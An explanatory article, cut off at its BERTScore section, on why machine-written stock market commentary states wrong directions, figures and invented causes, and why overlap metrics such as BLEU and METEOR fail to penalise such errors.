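# Wrong facts in machine-written market commentary: why automatic scores miss them and how human judges can find them

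## What a market comment is and how machines write one

A market comment is a short text, often one sentence, that describes how a share price or an index has moved by a stated time. News services publish them throughout the trading day. Programs can also write them from the prices alone. This is a branch of data-to-text generation, which means producing text from structured or numeric data such as a table or a price series. The programs write fluently, usually even when they get a fact wrong.

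On one trading day, the Nikkei 225, a Japanese stock index, stood at 16,349 yen at the midday break, 421 yen above the previous day's close. It had also risen the day before, so a human writer's headline described it as extending its gains. In *Prompting for Numerical Sequences*, Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2024) gave the same prices to a language model, which wrote, in translation, "The Nikkei 225 reversed course, falling 421 yen to close at 16,349". The level and the size of the move are correct, but the index rose. The researchers tried ten ways of laying out the prices, and four of them led to this same sentence. Only one produced a comment that matched the reference comment, which is the human-written comment for the same data. Another gave the rise and both figures correctly but used the word "rebounded", which is wrong because the index had not fallen the day before.

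### The task and the data

The system takes a time and two sequences of numbers, and writes a comment for that time. One sequence holds the day's index values at five-minute intervals, and the other holds the closing values of the last seven trading days. In the years the research covers, the market traded from 9:00 to 11:30 and from 12:30 to 15:00, which gives 31 values per session and at most 62 per day.

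The daily closes matter because of movement terms, the words for the direction or continuity of a price change. Four of the commonest in Japanese market news depend on two days at once:

| | Index rose the day before | Index fell the day before |
|---|---|---|
| Index is up today | extended its gains (*zoku-shin*) | rebounded (*han-patsu*) |
| Index is down today | turned down (*han-raku*) | continued to fall (*zoku-raku*) |

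A program with only today's prices and yesterday's close could choose the right row but would have to guess the column. The word "rebounded" above came from the wrong column.

Most research on the task uses Japanese headlines from one service, Nikkei Quick News. Kawarada and colleagues had 18,489 pairs of price data and comments, from December 2010 to September 2016. They used 15,035 for training, 1,759 for validation (making choices during development) and 1,695 for testing. Hamazono, Uehara and colleagues (2020), in *Market Comment Generation from Data with Noisy Alignments*, report the same counts but end the period in October 2016. Other papers use datasets of different sizes. Murakami, Watanabe and colleagues (2017) had 7,351 comments in *Learning to Generate Market Comments from Stock Prices*, on which most of the later work builds. Aoki, Miyazawa and colleagues (2018) had 20,093 in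 *Generating Market Comments Referring to External Resources*. Scores from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even where the task has the same name.

The comments are also only loosely matched to the prices they are paired with. Hamazono, Ishigaki and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Unpredictable Attributes in Market Comment Generation*. The raw prices come every 15 seconds, but the dataset keeps only the last value in each five-minute bin and pairs it with every comment from that bin. Their validation set has 1,751 comments but only 1,176 distinct inputs. For one market opening, three headlines share the same input. One reports a continued rise to 17,024 yen, up 9 yen, another reports the continued rise without figures, and the third reports that the index is up more than 100 yen.

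Comments also lag behind the market. In the 2020 paper, Hamazono and colleagues show a headline that reported a rebound at the 9:00 opening but went out at 9:19, when the index had already slipped 2 yen below the previous close. They found 341 training comments that contradict the direction of the latest price paired with them, about 3% of the comments that name a direction.

Kawarada and colleagues also print four comments from a single day, which show how much a reader has to supply in order to check one:

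| Time | Index level (yen) | Stated gain (yen) | Level minus gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 17,193 | 263 | 16,930 |
| 11:30 | 17,243 | 312 | 16,931 |
| 14:18, about 14:00 | not given | more than 500 | |
| 15:00 | 17,388 | 457 | 16,931 |

Each gain is measured from the previous day's close, which none of the comments mentions. Subtracting the gain from the index level puts that close at about 16,931, but the opening comment's figures give 16,930. The difference need not be an error, because the index has decimals and rounding the level and the gain separately can shift the result by a yen. For example, if the previous close was 16,930.6 and the index opened at 17,193.4, the gain is 262.8, which rounds to 263, while the level rounds to 17,193. Anyone who recomputes figures from published comments has to allow for a difference of a yen either way.

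The afternoon comment reported a gain of more than 500, which was true at 14:00 but would have been false an hour later. A gain that size puts the index above roughly 17,431, and by the close the gain had shrunk to 457. The same comment mentions buying across a wide range of stocks, which the index alone cannot confirm. The closing comment calls the rise the first in three days. A checker needs the daily closes to verify that, as the five-minute prices don't help.

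### Three kinds of system

Rule-based programs could write stock reports by 1983, but someone had to write the rules. Murakami and colleagues instead trained an encoder-decoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns the input into a vector (a list of numbers), and the decoder turns that vector into words, one at a time.

The prices first go through two transformations. Standardisation replaces each price $x_i$ with $(x_i - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the training data. The other transformation subtracts the previous day's close, so gains are positive and losses negative. The encoder processes the five-minute prices and the daily closes separately, and the decoder starts from both results. The decoder also receives a vector for the time of day at every word, which makes "opens" likely at 9:00 and "closing price" likely at 15:00.

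Figures were the hard part. A decoder of this type picks each word from a fixed vocabulary, and a number such as 457 may appear neither in the vocabulary nor in the input, because it is the result of a subtraction. Murakami and colleagues therefore added twelve extra items to the vocabulary, each of which stands for an arithmetic operation. Write $z$ for the latest price and $\Delta$ for its difference from the previous close. The operations are then:

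- $\Delta$ as it is, or rounded down or up to the nearest 10 or 100
- $z$ as it is, or rounded down or up to the nearest 100, 1,000 or 10,000

To prepare the training comments, the researchers replaced every figure with the operation whose result came closest to it. In a comment that gave the index as 16,610 yen, up 227 yen, they replaced 16,610 with "$z$" and 227 with "$\Delta$".

In the worked example, the previous close is 14,612 and the latest price is 14,508. The decoder produces a sentence in which the loss exceeds "$\Delta$ rounded down to the nearest 10" and the index falls to the level of "$z$ rounded down to the nearest 100". Ordinary code then fills these two slots. The loss is 104, so the first becomes 100, and the second becomes 14,500.

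This design makes the subtraction reliable, but the decoder can still pick the wrong operation. The system occasionally produced "Nikkei gains more than 0 yen", which can happen when, for example, the code rounds an 80-yen gain down to the nearest hundred. It also sometimes reported a gain of more than 200 yen when the index had gained more than 300. Murakami and colleagues call this imprecise rather than incorrect, which seems fair, though a trader might judge it more harshly.

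A specialist in financial engineering judged 85 of 100 comments from the best version informative, compared with 95 for human comments and 28 for a plain encoder-decoder without the additions. These were good results for 2017, but the researchers had asked the judge to ignore whether any outside information in a comment was correct, so an invented cause did not lower a system's score.

Later systems start from a pretrained model, which has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text, and train it further on examples of the task, a step called fine-tuning. Kawarada and colleagues fine-tuned a Japanese news version of BART, a pretrained encoder-decoder. Small networks convert the two price sequences into vectors of the size that BART accepts, and training makes the words of the human comments more probable given those vectors. For the midday break at 16,349 yen, the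 model produced a headline about Tokyo stocks falling because of Wall Street declines, a pause in the yen's weakening and profit-taking. The headline could be mistaken for a real one, but the direction is wrong and the input contained none of the three reasons.

A prompted model needs no further training. The user sends it an instruction and usually some worked examples, followed by the new prices. Kawarada and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo, now several generations old, with up to ten examples. They mainly compared ways of laying out the numbers, including a bare list, a table, code or markup, and full sentences. The layouts that put each price next to its time, such as a Python dictionary with entries like "15:00": 9988.05, got the best automatic scores.

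Prompting in this way moves the arithmetic back into the language model. The 421-yen gain in the opening example isn't in the prompt, so the model has to generate both the number and the word for its direction as text. Some newer systems return the calculations to ordinary code. *KAHAN* (Yang, Deng and Kan, 2025) describes a system in which a language model generates questions about each asset, then code to compute the answers. The system runs the code, and the model writes from the results.

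### What longer reports add

KAHAN produces market reports of a paragraph or more, which require a good deal more than a level and a direction. Yang, Liu and Kan (2024) built the *DATATALES* benchmark by matching about 4,900 published reports, on markets from equities to wheat, with price tables. The benchmark includes a test of numeric accuracy. They also examined 295 sentences from 20 reports by hand and noted which operations each involves.

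| Operation | Share of sentences | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 83% | the price at which a cattle future settled |
| Comparison | 62% | crude oil closed higher |
| Causal analysis | 38% | what drove a price move |
| Trend analysis | 32% | a continuous decline in the dollar |
| Subtraction | 20% | how many cents a price added |
| Prediction | 14% | the euro is likely to stay under pressure |
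| Rate of change | 13% | the Dow fell 0.65% |

The shares add up to far more than 100% because a sentence averages 2.6 operations. Most operations depend on lookup, so one misread price can make both a comparison and a percentage wrong in the same sentence. A checker also needs more history than the seven closes of the Nikkei task, because over a quarter of the references to data in these reports reach back more than a week.

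Twenty reports is a small sample, and the researchers had already trimmed the texts. They used ChatGPT to sort the sentences and dropped those about market context and outside events, which left 54% of the original length on average. Of the remaining sentences, 38% still explain a cause, which suggests that the share is higher in untrimmed reports.

Programs also often write that one thing caused another, although a table of prices can only show that the two moved together. Yang and colleagues sampled 30 reports from each system and found an average of 4.87 causal relationships per report from KAHAN with GPT-4o, compared with 1.53 from the same model with a plain prompt.

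### Hallucination, factual error and omission

A factual error is a statement that is false by the standard chosen for the evaluation, which might be the input data, the reference comment or the wider record. The 421-yen fall, for example, is false by all three.

A hallucination is a statement that the input data do not support, whether or not it is true. Aoki and colleagues tested a model whose only input was Nikkei prices. One of its comments attributed a higher opening to a weaker yen and a rise in US stocks. The model had no data on either, but its training comments contained many such phrases. A financial expert reviewed 100 of its comments and found that 49 mentioned something outside the Nikkei prices. The expert marked 13 of these as correct and 9 as wrong. The other 27 fitted neither label, for instance because the researchers' ten indices and exchange rates did not cover what the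 comment mentioned. By the definition above, all 49 contain a hallucination, but only 9 contain a known factual error about outside events, so an evaluator could correctly report either number depending on which kind of error they counted.

Longer reports mix the two in the same way. In *AI Analyst*, Fons, Kochkina and colleagues (2025) had language models write reports on a year of index prices, then sorted each segment into direct reference to the data, financial interpretation or external knowledge. One report linked the S&P 500's fall in early 2020 to the onset of COVID-19, a true statement that draws on external knowledge. Some reports cited a 200-day moving average that the models had not been given. Others put events in an impossible order, which a judge can catch without looking at the prices. For example, a peak in mid-December 2023 was "followed by" a decline in September and October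 of that year.

A text can omit facts even if every statement in it is true. The 2021 paper by Hamazono and colleagues includes two human-written headlines for the same Nikkei close. One reports that the index continued to fall, down 69 yen to 17,697. The other reports only the continued fall, and it is still a good headline. An omission can do more harm in a review of a whole year. Fons and colleagues noticed what looked like a tendency to describe rising or above-average periods and leave out low points. A judge who checked such a report sentence by sentence against the prices could find nothing wrong.

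## How language models come to state wrong figures and movements

At the midday break described earlier, the Nikkei 225 had extended its gains and was up 421 yen at 16,349. Kawarada and colleagues print eleven machine-written comments for that moment, of which one is correct. Ten came from gpt-3.5-turbo, one for each layout of the prices, and the other came from their fine-tuned BART model.

| Input layout or system | Movement term | Stated change (yen) | What is wrong |
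|---|---|---|---|
| HTML table | extended its gains | up 421 | nothing |
| LaTeX table | extended its gains | over 200 | size of the change |
| Plain table, one time per line | rebounded | up 421 | the previous day |
| Plain table, all times on one line; Python list; Python dictionary; Japanese sentences | turned down | down 421 | today's direction |
| Nested Python list | continued to fall sharply | down 421 | both days |
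| English sentences | turned down | down 121 | today's direction and the size |
| Bare list of numbers | turned down | down 80 | today's direction and the size |
| Fine-tuned BART | turned down | none | today's direction, with invented reasons |

All ten prompted comments state the level correctly, which is easy because the model only has to copy it from the input and round it. The size of the change requires a subtraction, and seven of the ten get that right too. Most comments get the direction wrong, with eight of the eleven reporting a fall.

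"Rebounded" is a milder error than "turned down" because it is at least right about today. The LaTeX comment is harder to judge because its Japanese text reads "over 200 yen", which is literally true of a 421-yen gain, though a news desk would be unlikely to put it that way. The paper's English translation reads "up 200 yen", which is false. Two judges could disagree about the comment just because one of them read the translation.

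One example from a midday break isn't enough to rank the layouts. HTML produced the correct comment here but had the lowest average word-overlap score of the ten. Errors were common, though. For each of the five systems tested, a human judge found more inconsistent comments than consistent ones. Both models are now old, so these results are best read as a record of how systems failed in the early 2020s.

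Two features of the set-up may help explain how a model can get 421 right and the sign wrong, although the experiment did not isolate either. One is word order. In these Japanese headlines the movement term comes before the figures, and a language model generates text from left to right. By the time it reaches the number, it has already written "turned down", and "421 yen lower" is the continuation that fits. This order is normal in the source material: in their 2021 paper, Hamazono and colleagues found that the most common pattern in regular market reports is movement, time, price, movement, price.

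The other feature is the inconsistent order of the data. In the printed examples, the five-minute prices run from newest to oldest, while the daily closes run from oldest to newest. A model that read both lists as oldest to newest would mistake a rising session for a falling one.

### Training pairs that do not match

A fine-tuned model learns from thousands of pairs of prices and human comments, and some of those pairs are wrong. The 2020 paper by Hamazono and colleagues follows one 29 January through three headlines. At 9:00 the index opened 86 yen up, and the first headline reported that. At 9:05 a longer headline repeated the 86 yen and added that high crude oil prices had helped. By then the gain was only 22 yen. (The third headline is the late one from 9:19 described earlier.)

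The 9:05 headline is a fair account of the opening, but the dataset pairs it with the price at 9:05. The system of Murakami and colleagues replaces each figure in a training comment with the arithmetic operation whose result is closest to it. With a gain of 22, the operations on the change give 22, 20, 0, 30 and 100. The closest to 86 is 100, the gain rounded up to the nearest hundred. So under that rule, this pair gives the model an example of reporting a 22-yen gain as 100 yen.

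The 341 contradictory training comments mentioned earlier don't include cases like this one, because that count covers only comments whose direction word disagrees with the latest price, and at 9:05 the index was still up. The number of mismatched pairs must therefore be higher than 341, perhaps much higher, since a delay can more easily make the amount wrong than the direction.

Hamazono and colleagues tried to repair this inside the model. They gave it the price series as it stood at several earlier five-minute steps, and let it choose which step to calculate from. For each figure the model weighs pairs made up of a time step $k$ and an operation $o$. Several pairs can give the same number, so the probability of writing a value $w$ adds them up:

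$$p(w) = \sum_{(k,o)\,:\,o(x_k)=w} \alpha_k \, q(o)$$

Here $x_k$ is the price at step $k$, $\alpha_k$ is the weight the model puts on that step, and $q(o)$ is the probability of the operation. At 9:05 such a model can go back to the 9:00 price and get 86. Most versions beat the earlier system on direction words, although adding time steps did not reliably help.

A model that learns the news desk's practice well will write at 9:05 what was true at 9:00. A trader who reads the comment as a statement about the current price will be misled.

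### Reasons that are not in the prices

The mention of crude oil in the 9:05 headline is a different problem. The input contains only Nikkei prices, so no time step includes information about crude oil.

Fine-tuning makes the human comments more probable given the input. Suppose that 30 of every 100 comments on a rising market attribute the rise to a weaker yen. If the input doesn't include the yen's exchange rate, the best the model can do is give that phrase a probability of 30% whenever the market rises, whatever the yen did that day. If no other continuation is more probable, a system that always picks the most probable one will attribute every rise to a weaker yen. Leaving the reason out would increase the training loss whenever the human writer had included one, and nothing in training rewards the model for checking whether the reason is true.

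The problem also occurs outside finance. In the 2021 paper, Hamazono and colleagues contrast two ways of building a dataset. Crowd workers can write the texts under instructions to mention only what is in the input, or researchers can collect texts that professionals wrote for readers. Market comments are of the second kind, as are the basketball summaries in the RotoWire dataset, which often contain facts missing from the box scores.

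They also found that the prices determine little about a comment. A classifier given only the prices correctly classified reports as regular or prompted by an event 78.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for always guessing "regular". For whether the news service had marked a comment as important, the corresponding figures were 65.9% and 63.0%.

House style was somewhat easier to predict, at 73.4% against 62.7%. The headlines come in two styles, one starting with "Nikkei 225" and the other with "Tokyo Stock Exchange". The two most common patterns in the Nikkei style include a price, and neither occurs in the Tokyo Stock Exchange style. BART's midday headline is in the Tokyo Stock Exchange style and gives no figure. Once the model had started in that style and written "turned down", reasons for a fall were the natural continuation.

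When Hamazono and colleagues supplied the missing information as labels for style and importance, the model's direction words became more accurate, as did its style. They also cut phrases about US shares and exchange rates from the training headlines. This removes many of the examples that teach a model to invent reasons, but it also leaves the model with less practice at giving any reasons at all.

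Prompted models can also learn from their examples to give reasons that the data don't support. The worked example in Kawarada and colleagues' published prompt template is a headline that credits the yen for a rise in leading stocks, but the accompanying prices can't confirm that the yen was the cause.

### Weak reading of number series

gpt-3.5-turbo may have reversed the direction so often because it read series of numbers badly. Mismatched training pairs can't explain the reversals, because nobody had fine-tuned the model on such pairs. Arai, Ishigaki and colleagues (2025) directly tested how well language models read series of numbers in *Evaluating LLMs’ Ability to Understand Numerical Time Series for Text Generation*, using questions whose answers are plain numbers, years or comparison signs.

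They took 2,360 yearly series from published line charts, set 18 tasks, and used Python scripts to compute the correct answers. Each prompt contained five worked examples and an instruction to give only the answer. For calculated values, they accepted any answer within 5% of the correct result. The table shows scores in percent for four of the models, with a slash between the scores where a row covers two tasks.

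| Task | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | GPT-4o | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest / smallest value | 98 / 95 | 98 / 97 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
| Largest / smallest value in a range of years | 35 / 32 | 60 / 56 | 76 / 70 | 97 / 96 |
| Year of the largest / smallest value | 39 / 38 | 80 / 74 | 94 / 91 | 100 / 98 |
| Local peaks / dips | 34 / 28 | 14 / 44 | 64 / 52 | 82 / 79 |
| Years above / below a threshold | 82 / 74 | 89 / 84 | 98 / 98 | 100 / 100 |
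| Average / sum | 49 / 13 | 25 / 14 | 74 / 50 | 100 / 100 |
| Average / sum in a range of years | 25 / 26 | 11 / 21 | 30 / 48 | 23 / 90 |
| Difference between two years | 26 | 84 | 79 | 97 |
| Which of two years is higher | 57 | 83 | 83 | 99 |
| Missing value, by linear interpolation | 50 | 77 | 90 | 100 |
| Next value, by linear regression | 27 | 27 | 26 | 56 |

The scores for peaks, dips and thresholds combine the share of the right points that a model found with the share of its answers that were right. The other scores measure plain accuracy.

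The most relevant row for market comments is the one that tests which of two years has the higher value. GPT-3.5-turbo got 57% right, and guessing would get about 50%. A movement term needs two such comparisons, one between today's price and the last close and one between the last two closes. If the errors were independent, GPT-3.5-turbo would get both right about 32% of the time, GPT-4o about 69% and o1 about 98%. These estimates are rough because the benchmark picks its two years at random, whereas a market comment always compares the same few positions. Still, they make the run of false falls in the opening table seem much less surprising.

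The 5% tolerance also makes the models look slightly more accurate than a news desk would consider them. If the actual gain was 421 yen, a model could write 440 and still be marked correct.

Most models find the largest or smallest value much less reliably when the question is limited to a range of years. Even GPT-4o's accuracy at finding the largest value drops from 100% to 76%. The model has to select the right part of the series and then search it, and either step can fail. Arai and colleagues give an example from a small model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to work through problems in writing. It listed the right values, including 1.70 for 2008, but concluded that the largest was 0.76.

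The results for averaging within a range are strange. o1 scored 23%, after scoring 90% on sums within a range and 100% on averages of the whole series. A small Llama 2 model scored 30%, and no model scored above 31%. Arai and colleagues suggest that having to count the values before dividing makes errors more likely, which may be true for the small reasoning model they examined but is harder to believe of o1. When the strongest and weakest models score alike on one task, the wording of the question or the answer key may also be at fault, although the researchers checked ten answers per task and found them correct.

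### Habits from fine-tuning

Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, found that one small model performed worse after training on financial text and calculations, which suggests that weak arithmetic is not the whole problem. They started from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general model with 7 billion parameters, and asked it to summarise 240 short financial texts. Of these, 160 were synthetic and 80 came from the annual reports that US companies file with their regulator. Half the texts contained no absolute amounts, so the model must have invented any sum of money in its summaries of them.

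They then trained several versions and counted the summaries that contained an invented amount with a currency sign. (This is the easiest to detect of the three levels into which they sort invented quantities.)

| Version | Training examples | Summaries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 5.4% |
| Financial language | 1,000 | 82.5% |
| Financial language, more of it | 3,500 | 64.6% |
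| Financial language, questions and answers, calculations | 3,500 | 90.8% |

The paper's abstract gives 98% for the last version, but the results tables give 90.8%, which matches the underlying count of 218 of 240. For the original model, the paper gives both 5.4% and 5.8%, while its counts come to 15 of 240, or 6.25%. This difference hardly matters, because Li and Liu attribute 14 of the 15 to false alarms, in which the detector flagged an amount that the model had correctly copied from a company filing, so the original model's true rate was close to zero.

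The jump to 82.5% is far too large to be noise, and it came from training on only 1,000 examples of financial writing. The trained model had learned what financial summaries usually contain and included it even when it wasn't in the source. Li and Liu call this template injection. The words "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of this version's summaries, and "USD 3.3 billion" in 37%. The version also trained on calculations wrote "USD 1011 million" in half of its summaries.

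One source text reported that a company's data centre revenue had grown by 142% and gave no amounts. The original model's summary kept the 142%. The summary from the version trained on financial language gave revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13%, an operating cash flow of USD 1038 million and a decline in operating income. All four claims are invented, but the summary reads like a routine earnings note.

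Real figures in the source only partly prevented invented amounts. The version trained on financial language invented amounts in 96.7% of its summaries when the source had none, and in 69.2% when it had some. For the version trained on calculations, the rates were 90.0% and 91.7%, so real figures made no useful difference. Market commentary is closer to the condition with figures in the source, because its input is full of numbers.

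Li and Liu go further and argue that the calculation exercises made things worse, but the evidence for this is weaker. That version had 3.5 times as many training examples, so the amount of training, rather than its content, may have been responsible. To test this, they trained a version on 3,500 examples of financial language alone. It invented amounts less often, at a rate of 64.6%, and they conclude that the increase comes from the content of the training rather than the amount.

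But on synthetic texts, the control version tended to repeat one sentence until it ran out of space, which left it little room to invent anything. Li and Liu accept that this lowers the 64.6%, yet they treat the 26-point gap between it and the 90.8% as unaffected. The gap is measured from the lowered figure, so it is affected too. That leaves the smaller difference between 82.5% and 90.8%, which is statistically significant but doesn't separate the effect of volume from that of content.

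A separate test shows that better arithmetic did not solve the problem. A version trained only on calculations came within 1% of the right answer on 32% of 50 problems, while the original model did so on none. The training improved the model's arithmetic, but none of its examples covered a case where the number should be left out.

It is uncertain how far this applies to other models. The training texts were synthetic and fairly uniform, which probably makes stock phrases easier to memorise, and a larger model's output might stay closer to its original restraint. Even so, a polished financial style is no evidence of accuracy, and an evaluator can check for template injection with little effort by searching a batch of outputs for recurring amounts.

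### How newer models do on financial reports

Two benchmarks from 2026 test much stronger models. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) tests deep research agents, which plan an investigation, search the web and write a long report with citations. The agents date from 2025 and all have newer successors. Each wrote reports on S&P 500 companies in the format of one of two professional research firms. One model judge then extracted the claims from each report, and a second compared each claim with its cited web page.

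| Share of claims | OpenAI | Perplexity | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited page supports the claim | 86.0% | 75.6% | 69.6% | 53.2% |
| Cited page does not contain the claim | 11.2% | 18.5% | 17.3% | 34.1% |
| Judge could not check the citation | 2.9% | 5.9% | 13.1% | 12.7% |
| Numeric claims supported | 84.9% | 73.7% | 68.8% | 50.2% |
| Descriptive claims supported | 89.4% | 88.7% | 75.4% | 61.9% |

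For all four agents, claims with numbers did worse than claims without. The results also depended on the report's format. In the other firm's format, Gemini's share of supported claims fell to 45.0%, mostly because the judge could not check 43.3% of its citations.

An unsupported claim here is a hallucination in the sense used earlier, but it may well be true. One report correctly valued a takeover of the software company Ansys at about $35 billion, but cited a press release at a web address that had never existed, so a reader could not use the citation to confirm the amount. Another reported that the British competition authority closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the page it cited gives the date as 3 November, so a reader who trusted the citation would be wrong about the date.

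Haque and colleagues also describe reports that contradict themselves. In one, the assumed revenue growth was 8% a year from 2022 to 2029, but the table showed revenue rising from $128.7 billion to $250.0 billion, which is nearly 10% a year. At 8%, revenue would have reached about $221 billion. The researchers suspect that the agents research each section separately and never reconcile the results. Each number can look reasonable by itself, so a judge who checks one sentence at a time will miss this kind of error.

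The results for human analysts' reports can't be compared directly with those in the table, because the claims were checked differently. Each agent's claim had to match one particular page, but the analysts rarely gave citations, so a model judge searched the whole web for support. For one of the two firms, the judge confirmed 75.9% of the analysts' claims, could not verify 19.4% and marked 4.7% as errors, some of which turned out to be rounding or conflicting sources.

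*FinReasoning* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests separately the steps that lead to a wrong figure. The benchmark has 4,800 items in Chinese, and one part sets three kinds of task using a database of Chinese share prices and company accounts from 2023 to 2025. Across 19 models, the average score was 79.8 for checking whether a sentence matches the database, 57.6 for calculating a financial indicator and 50.9 for applying a rule of financial analysis, such as a test for a trend. GPT-5 scored 88.3, 72.8 and 68.5 on these tasks. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than GPT-5 on checking sentences (94.3) but lower on applying rules (56.8).

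These scores reflect whether the model returned a usable answer and consulted the right data, as well as whether its answer was correct, so readers can see where errors arise. On the rule tasks, GPT-5 always returned a usable answer, and 63.0% of its answers were correct. It scored only 64.7 for picking the right records and 77.8 for picking the right fields. Many of the errors seem to arise before any calculation, when the model looks up the wrong company, date or column.

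The three models in the test that were fine-tuned for finance scored near the bottom. This agrees with Li and Liu but doesn't clearly confirm their finding, because the three models build on Qwen2.5, an older generation than the Qwen3 models that beat them. In addition, one of the three, DianJin-R1-7B, scored 6.9 on the rule tasks mainly because only 16% of its answers were in a usable form.

Zhu and colleagues also planted errors in long financial texts and asked the models to find, explain and correct them. The models explained errors better than they corrected them, by about 10 points for factual errors and 24 for errors of logic. A model asked to repair its own draft may therefore explain an error convincingly but replace it with another.

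### What better models and ordinary code can fix

The reversed directions in the opening table should now be much rarer. Accuracy on comparing two values rose from 57% with GPT-3.5-turbo to 99% with o1, which is already an old model, and accuracy on subtracting them rose from 26% to 97%.

For a one-sentence market comment, a few lines of code can calculate the price changes and choose the movement term, so the language model does not have to. The code subtracts the last close from the latest price, subtracts the close before that from the last close, and chooses the term from the signs of the two results. At the midday break, this gives a gain of 421 yen after a gain the day before, so the term is "extended its gains". The model then only has to put the results into a sentence, and a second piece of code can check that it has not changed them.

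Code helps less with choosing what to calculate. It will subtract two prices correctly even if the model has supplied the wrong date, and GPT-5's scores for picking records suggest that such mistakes were still common in 2025. In a longer report the model also chooses which comparisons to make, and a correct subtraction doesn't show that a different starting date would have given a different impression.

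Better arithmetic also doesn't make an explanation true. KAHAN, the system described earlier, runs code for its calculations, but its reports include more causal explanations than reports the same model writes from a plain prompt. Some of these explanations may be good, but a checker needs the day's news as well as the prices to find out.

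## Why word overlap and similarity scores miss wrong facts

Researchers who build market-comment systems usually compare them first by automatic scores, most commonly BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore. Each measures how similar a generated comment is to the reference comment for the same data. None of them takes the prices as input, so a wrong figure can lower the score only by making the text less similar to the reference.

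### BLEU

IBM researchers published BLEU in 2002 to evaluate machine translation. It counts n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens (words, numbers or punctuation marks). For each $n$ from 1 to 4, the precision $p_n$ is the share of the generated text's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram in the reference can be matched only once, a rule called clipping. Without clipping, the comment "yen yen yen yen" would have a perfect $p_1$ whenever the reference contained the word "yen".

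The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the length of the generated text and $r$ the length of the reference. The penalty is there because a very short text can have high precision while leaving most of the content out.

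Take the 11:30 comment from the day of four comments described earlier, in English translation. It starts with "Nikkei 225 rebounded, closing of the morning session at 17,243 yen" and, after a comma, ends with "an increase of 312 yen." With punctuation marks as separate tokens and 17,243 as one token, the whole sentence has 19 tokens, and so 18 two-token sequences, 17 of three tokens and 16 of four. Suppose that a system writes exactly this sentence but with 213 in place of 312. The change breaks one single token, two pairs, three triples and three four-token sequences. The lengths are equal, so there is no brevity penalty:

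$$\left(\frac{18}{19} \cdot \frac{16}{18} \cdot \frac{14}{17} \cdot \frac{13}{16}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.87$$

If the system keeps 312 but writes "decrease" for "increase", the score is 0.85. The reversed direction lowers the score slightly more than the wrong figure does, but only because the word is further from the end of the sentence and so belongs to four four-token sequences instead of three. Correcting "an decrease" to "a decrease" lowers the score again, to 0.79. On a scale of 100, the reversed direction takes off about 15 points and the corrected article about 6 more.

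An accurate comment might be worded differently from the reference: "By midday the Nikkei 225 was up 312 yen at 17,243 yen." The reference contains 9 of its 13 tokens, 5 of its 12 pairs, 1 of its 11 triples and none of its 10 four-token sequences. The comment scores 0 because the score uses the geometric mean of these four fractions, and one of them is zero.

Smoothing avoids the zero score, but the accurate paraphrase still scores far below the comment with the wrong figure. One common method adds 1 to the number of matches and to the total for every $n$ above 1. With this method, the paraphrase scores 0.17, after a brevity penalty of 0.63, and the comment with the wrong figure stays at 0.87. Another method, which replaces only the zero counts with small values, gives the paraphrase 0.12.

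BLEU's designers meant it for whole test sets, and this also changes the picture. At that level the program adds up the matches and the totals across all comments before it computes the precisions. Take a test set of just two comments, the one with 213 and the accurate paraphrase, each compared with the same reference. The pooled precisions are 27/32, 21/30, 15/28 and 13/26, the brevity penalty is 0.83, and the score is 0.52. The zero has disappeared, but all 13 of the matching four-token sequences come from the comment with the wrong figure. (Papers usually multiply BLEU by 100, so they would print this as 52.)

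### METEOR

Banerjee and Lavie (2005) designed METEOR to fix several of these weaknesses. They point out that a single zero among its component scores can make BLEU meaningless for one sentence, and that BLEU does not measure recall, the share of the reference that the generated text covers.

METEOR pairs up individual words in stages. It first pairs identical words, then words with the same stem ("computer" and "computers"), then synonyms from a dictionary. With $P$ as the matched share of the generated text and $R$ as the matched share of the reference, it computes a mean that gives most of the weight to recall, then reduces it if the matched words are scattered:

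$$F = \frac{10PR}{R + 9P}, \qquad \text{METEOR} = F\left(1 - 0.5\left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{\text{matches}}\right)^{3}\right)$$

A chunk is a run of matched words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. The comment with 213 has 18 matches in two chunks, so the reduction is under a tenth of a percent and the score is 0.95. The accurate paraphrase has 9 matches in six chunks and scores 0.42.

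| Generated comment | Accurate? | BLEU | BLEU, smoothed | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the reference, but 213 yen | no | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| As the reference, but "decrease" | no | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| As the reference, but "fell" and "a decrease" | no | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| By midday the Nikkei 225 was **up** 312 yen at 17,243 yen. | yes | 0 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| By midday the Nikkei 225 was **down** 312 yen at 17,243 yen. | no | 0 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

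The last two rows show the worst case. "Up" does not occur in the reference, so replacing it with "down" loses no matches and the score stays the same. An error changes an overlap score only if it affects a word that would otherwise have matched, so fewer errors can affect the score when a system phrases its comments more freely.

Very common words also have a large influence on these scores. *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (2020) reports that removing the word "a" throughout a set of human-written image captions cut BLEU by 53.8% and METEOR by 17.9%. Replacing the word "people" lowered each score by less than 0.4 points, although it took away far more of the captions' meaning. The equivalents in market headlines are words such as "Nikkei", "yen" and "closing", which a system can get right without using the price data.

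METEOR can match synonyms, which might help with market language, but its full set of dictionaries exists for only a few languages. On Japanese comments, the score may be little more than exact matching with a different formula.

### BERTScore

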